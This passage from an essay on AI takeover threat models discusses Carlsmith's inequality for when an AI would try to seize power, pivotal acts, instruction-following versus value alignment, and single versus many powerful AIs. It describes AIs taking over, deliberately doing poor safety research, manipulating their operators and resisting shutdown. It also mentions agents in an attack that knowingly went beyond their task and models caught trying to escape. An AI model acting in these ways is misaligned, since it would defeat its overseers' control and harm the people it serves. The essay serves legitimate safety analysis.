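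A leader that slows down also gives others more time to prepare. Suppose it is four months ahead, an attack takes three months and a defence takes one. Its AI could win, because the rival would need five months to catch up and prepare a defence. If the leader spends two and a half months of its lead on extra testing, the rival needs only two and a half months, and its AI can defend itself in time. This helps people only if the rival's AI is reasonably safe.

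Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attacking is often quicker than defending, at least in computer security when both sides spend little. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. The advantage may move to the defender once it spends enough to find nearly all the flaws. This model also leaves out people and weaker AIs, who could start fixing flaws before either powerful AI existed.

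### How good an AI's motives need to be

An AI that could take control might still decide not to. Carlsmith compares the AI's best plan for seizing power with the best thing it could do while behaving well. In a simplified version, it tries to take over if

p × V + (1 − p) × F > B,

where p is its chance of success, V is how much it values success, F is how much it values the result of failing, and B is how much it values behaving well.

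Suppose V is 100, F is 0 and B is 40. The AI will try to take control only if it thinks its chance of success is above 40%. If good defences keep that chance at 5%, it behaves, although it would rather be in charge. If the chance is 95%, it behaves only if it values good behaviour at 95 or more.

A high threshold therefore lets developers combine imperfect motives with imperfect constraints. They can make a takeover less likely to succeed, make failure worse for the AI, or give it more of what it wants when it behaves. With a low threshold, they need an AI that wouldn't take over even if it easily could. The values in the example are invented, and nobody can measure them in a real AI.

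Carlsmith also considers what the AI would have to do to take control. An AI that hates lying might reject a plan that requires it. But if takeover is easy, the AI can probably find another plan that involves nothing it regards as a lie. Carlsmith thinks developers might still block most routes to takeover if they could reliably make an AI unwilling to lie, hack, manipulate people or do anything its overseers would object to.

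### Working in the range below the threshold

A high threshold would give developers the "sweet spot" that Carlsmith hopes for in *AI for AI safety*, where AIs are useful but can't take over. The safety work those AIs did would let developers handle a somewhat stronger AI, which could do more of the same work.

The first AIs in the range wouldn't need good motives, because a rebellion would fail. Some useful AIs might not be able to plan one. Carlsmith expects a lot of valuable work from systems that don't make coherent plans, that know little about their own situation, or that care only about the near future.

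In another essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith says that success depends on progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate its risks, and the ability to hold back its capabilities.

Without enough progress on safety, the range may be too narrow. Critics point out that anyone who could build a powerful AI without bad goals wouldn't need its help with alignment. This objection is weaker if people can check the AI's work. They can confirm a security flaw by exploiting it, but they may not be able to tell whether a proposed alignment method will work on an AI that nobody has built.

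An AI that can't seize power might also do poor safety research on purpose. Carlsmith distinguishes between preventing an AI from going rogue and getting it to do a task as well as it can, and thinks failing at the second is often less serious. In safety research, though, that failure could be very serious, since a subtle mistake might leave the next, stronger AI free to take control. So a developer would want independent checks on the research, ideally from a different kind of AI.

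Without restraint, developers may also pass through the range too quickly. Suppose it is six doublings wide, measured in the quality of AI software. If software quality doubles every four and a half months, developers have 27 months in the range. If better defences also raise the threshold by one doubling every nine months, they have 54 months. But if software quality doubles every month, they have six months, and the same improvement in defences adds less than a month. To keep developers in the range for longer during an intelligence explosion, defences would have to improve much faster too.

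Without good ways to evaluate risks, developers may not know where the range ends. Suppose a developer thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 doublings above its present AI. If the developer moves up by three doublings, it has a 30% chance of crossing the threshold. Better tests could reduce this uncertainty, but the threshold also moves as the world's defences change.

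A developer could stop well short of its best estimate, but it would give up capability that a rival might use. Stopping early is much more practical if rivals agree to the same limit.

### Using a limited AI to stop everyone else

A low threshold leaves less room for this kind of work, but it may have one advantage. If a fairly modest AI could overpower the world's defences, a developer might use one to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system, a step known as a *pivotal act*.

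Yudkowsky described an AI that would carry out a series of limited orders from people. One proposal was for such an AI to design microscopic machines that would destroy the chips used for AI. The AI would be constrained because it would need only a few abilities and would never have to decide what was good for humanity. Yudkowsky still expected it to be extremely difficult to build, but easier than an AI that people could trust to run the world.

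The operators could use the same abilities to seize power. Bales notes that AI could disempower most of humanity by letting a small group take control of everyone else. Constraints that stop an AI from acting on its own don't prevent this if the group can remove them or order the AI to attack. Even a group that only wanted to prevent dangerous AI would have enormous power if it could destroy everyone else's chips.

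Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, doubts that the first suitable AI could carry out anything so neat. If AI improves gradually, that first AI would have to hack into rival projects to sabotage them, then watch the world for new ones. China might regard sabotage of its AI project as an act of war. The people in charge might also be too frightened to try, and a company that did try would probably be breaking the law.

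One critic thought Herd was contradicting himself, because he also worried that whoever attacked first with a powerful AI would win. The critic argued that if this were true, a pivotal act should be feasible, since it would itself be a first attack. If a pivotal act were too hard, an attacker couldn't stop others from building new AIs and overtaking it either. Herd replied that a pivotal act could succeed and still kill a lot of people, so responsible leaders might put it off until someone worse did it.

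Herd's answer seems right, but the critic's point still rules out some combinations of beliefs. Someone who thinks defences will easily defeat a pivotal act should also be less worried about a surprise attack by a rogue AI of similar ability. The two needn't be equally hard, though, since preventing others from taking over might require less power than ruling them.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists first-strike instability among the dangers of putting one organisation in control, since several rivals already have weapons that could destroy civilisation. A government that expected a pivotal act against it would have a reason to attack before the AI was ready. Keeping the plan secret might avoid this, but would remove most outside checks on the people making it.

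### Following instructions or sharing human values

Herd thinks an AI that follows instructions is easier to build than one that shares human values, and that companies are more likely to try to build it.

Herd compares such an AI to a good employee. If the boss asks for more sales of one product, the employee doesn't get them by ruining sales of another. If the boss asks for a new European division, the employee presents a plan before spending the budget. The AI would have to work out what its operators meant, tell them what it was about to do, and stop if they asked. Herd calls this "do what I mean and check."

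Developers wouldn't first have to decide what a good future looks like and describe it precisely enough for a machine. They could correct mistakes as they noticed them, and ask the AI what it believed or how a planned change might affect its goals. Herd expects a partly aligned AI to help improve its own alignment in this way. He also thinks that companies have strong commercial reasons to choose obedience, because most customers want help with their own plans, and that the people running AI projects would rather keep the power to decide what their AI does.

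Herd admits that an AI could follow instructions in disastrous ways. It might seize power to make sure it could carry out every future order, or manipulate its operators into giving orders it preferred. It would also need to accept being switched off, even though it can't follow new instructions while it is off. If it was already deceiving its operators, asking it for the truth wouldn't help. Replacing part of the AI with a better design could also change its goals.

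His proposal therefore depends on having time to notice and fix such problems, so it suits a high threshold much better than a low one, where an early misunderstanding could be impossible to correct. Getting AI to follow instructions is still a hard problem, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Many of the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task and carried on.

An AI that follows instructions also doesn't give its operators better judgment. One reader worried that people who prefer flattery would end up with flattering AIs, even if they had told the AIs to be honest. This problem matters most for questions that nobody can quickly check, such as whether an alignment method will work on a much stronger AI.

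### When many people have obedient AIs

Herd thinks that even if AIs reliably do what their operators want, disaster could follow if many people each had an AI that could improve itself. Somebody might tell an AI to hide, build its own factories and develop new weapons until it could take over the world. Each operator would therefore have a reason to strike first.

The number of operators matters a great deal. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of attempting a takeover, and any attempt succeeds. With nine operators, the chance of a takeover within 50 years is

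1 − 0.999^(9 × 50) ≈ 36%.

With a thousand operators, it is about 63% in the first year alone. Herd thinks a few governments with powerful AIs might keep the peace for a while, much as nine countries now do with nuclear weapons, but probably not forever.

Some readers were more hopeful. One expected every operator to have an extremely capable adviser that would warn them if a race was heading for disaster and suggest a way to cooperate. Another doubted that attackers would have such an advantage outside a few fields such as biology. A third thought more participants would strengthen deterrence, because everyone else could unite against an attacker. Such deterrence works only if the others survive long enough to respond and can tell who attacked them.

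None of the replies convinced Herd that such a world would be safe. He came to hope that the danger would be so obvious to the first people with powerful AI that they would agree to ban the technology's spread, enforce the ban with their own AIs and share the benefits widely. Such an agreement would be difficult to reach, but it would avoid some of the dangers of one company acting alone.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, describes a more hopeful future in *Machines of Faithful Obedience*. He believes developers will be able to build AIs of any level of intelligence that follow the intent of their instructions and report honestly on what they do. He doesn't expect every AI to be like this, but he thinks people could cope with some bad ones as long as responsible people run the vast majority of the computing power used by AIs and society makes defence easier relative to attack.

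If obedient AIs in responsible hands used 95% of the computing power, they would outnumber the rest by 19 to 1, assuming all the AIs were equally efficient. That would be a strong defence if taking control required a comparable share of the world's computers, but a poor one if a single engineered disease or hidden factory were enough. Barak and Herd both think that following instructions is achievable, so they disagree mainly about how much an AI would need to take control.

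Barak compares alignment to encryption, where a slightly longer key makes a code vastly harder to break. He notes that nobody knows whether putting more resources into alignment would improve reliability as dramatically. He worries most about partial success, in which AIs seem safe enough to use widely and people discover the dangerous exceptions too late.

Barak also thinks competition can improve safety, because it gives companies a reason to release their models, and wider use exposes problems that internal tests miss. A company with a monopoly might instead keep its best models private and use them to train their successors. Companies with rivals still need internal safeguards, since most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. And he expects competition to leave companies spending too little on safety.

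A commenter doubted that companies would insist on obedience before using an AI. Under pressure, the commenter argued, companies might deploy models they had caught trying to escape or sabotage research, and more capable models might hide their aims well enough to pass every check. Barak compared this to software security, where many companies did the minimum for years and Microsoft made security its top priority in 2002 only after huge scandals. He wants AI companies to act sooner. OpenAI's quick return to hacking tests in July 2026 is closer to what the commenter expected, though its later pauses are more encouraging.

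Perfect obedience has its own dangers. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false and didn't report it as an attack. Barak points out that governments are unlikely to choose AIs that would disobey in such a situation or leak evidence of illegal spying. He suggests keeping people involved in the most important decisions and requiring government AIs to put the constitution and other laws above their orders. Such an AI would be less obedient to a president but also harder for a president to use in a coup.

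### Is one powerful AI safer than many?

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) contrasts a future in which one AI controls everything with one in which many AIs have roughly equal power. Beren notes that until recently most discussion of advanced AI assumed there would be only one.

Leonard Dung, who co-wrote the critique of racing discussed earlier, thinks having many AIs could keep people alive even if none of the AIs shared human goals. If one tried to take control, others might stop it. He suggests that no human has yet destroyed humanity partly because no one person has the power to do it and large groups find it hard to organise.

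Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the two futures with an example. Suppose each powerful AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If there is only one, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are very many, about 10% of them will be aligned.

Dung was responding to an earlier paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), who reply in *AI Survival Stories*. They begin with a similar model. If the AIs bargain peacefully, the aligned ones should get a share of the world's resources roughly equal to their share of the population. Most people would probably prefer a guaranteed tenth of the resources to a one-in-ten chance of getting all of them, because the first tenth provides food and shelter while the last adds little.

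One way to represent this is to value a share of resources at its square root. A guaranteed tenth is then worth √0.1, or about 0.32, while a 10% chance of everything is worth 0.1. Having many AIs would then still be better unless they had more than about a 68% chance of destroying humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons why the simple model may be too favourable to having many AIs. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining, bad AIs might be able to destroy humanity even if good ones wanted to protect it, and safety might make the good AIs weaker. If 10% of AIs are good but each has only half the bargaining power of a bad one, the good AIs' share of the resources falls from 10% to about 5%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say which future is safer.

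The answer also depends on how likely each AI is to be safe. In the earlier example with five companies, a takeover needed at least three bad AIs, and the risk was 0.9% when each AI had a 10% chance of being bad. If each has a 90% chance instead, the risk rises to about 99%, which is higher than the 90% risk from a single AI. Relying on several AIs therefore helps most when developers are fairly good at alignment, unless bad AIs find it hard to cooperate.

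Choosing one AI would also mean choosing who controls it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that people would compete ruthlessly to run an organisation with so much power, and that a single accident or theft could be catastrophic. The organisation would probably also test its AI less than many independent groups would, so the AI could deceive it more easily.

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that many competing AIs can disempower humans just as one can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that people could keep some influence by joining alliances, as small countries do. But small countries usually have something to offer their allies, such as a port, a vote or soldiers. People would start with their property and legal authority over AIs, which would help them bargain only as long as enough of the AIs respected both.
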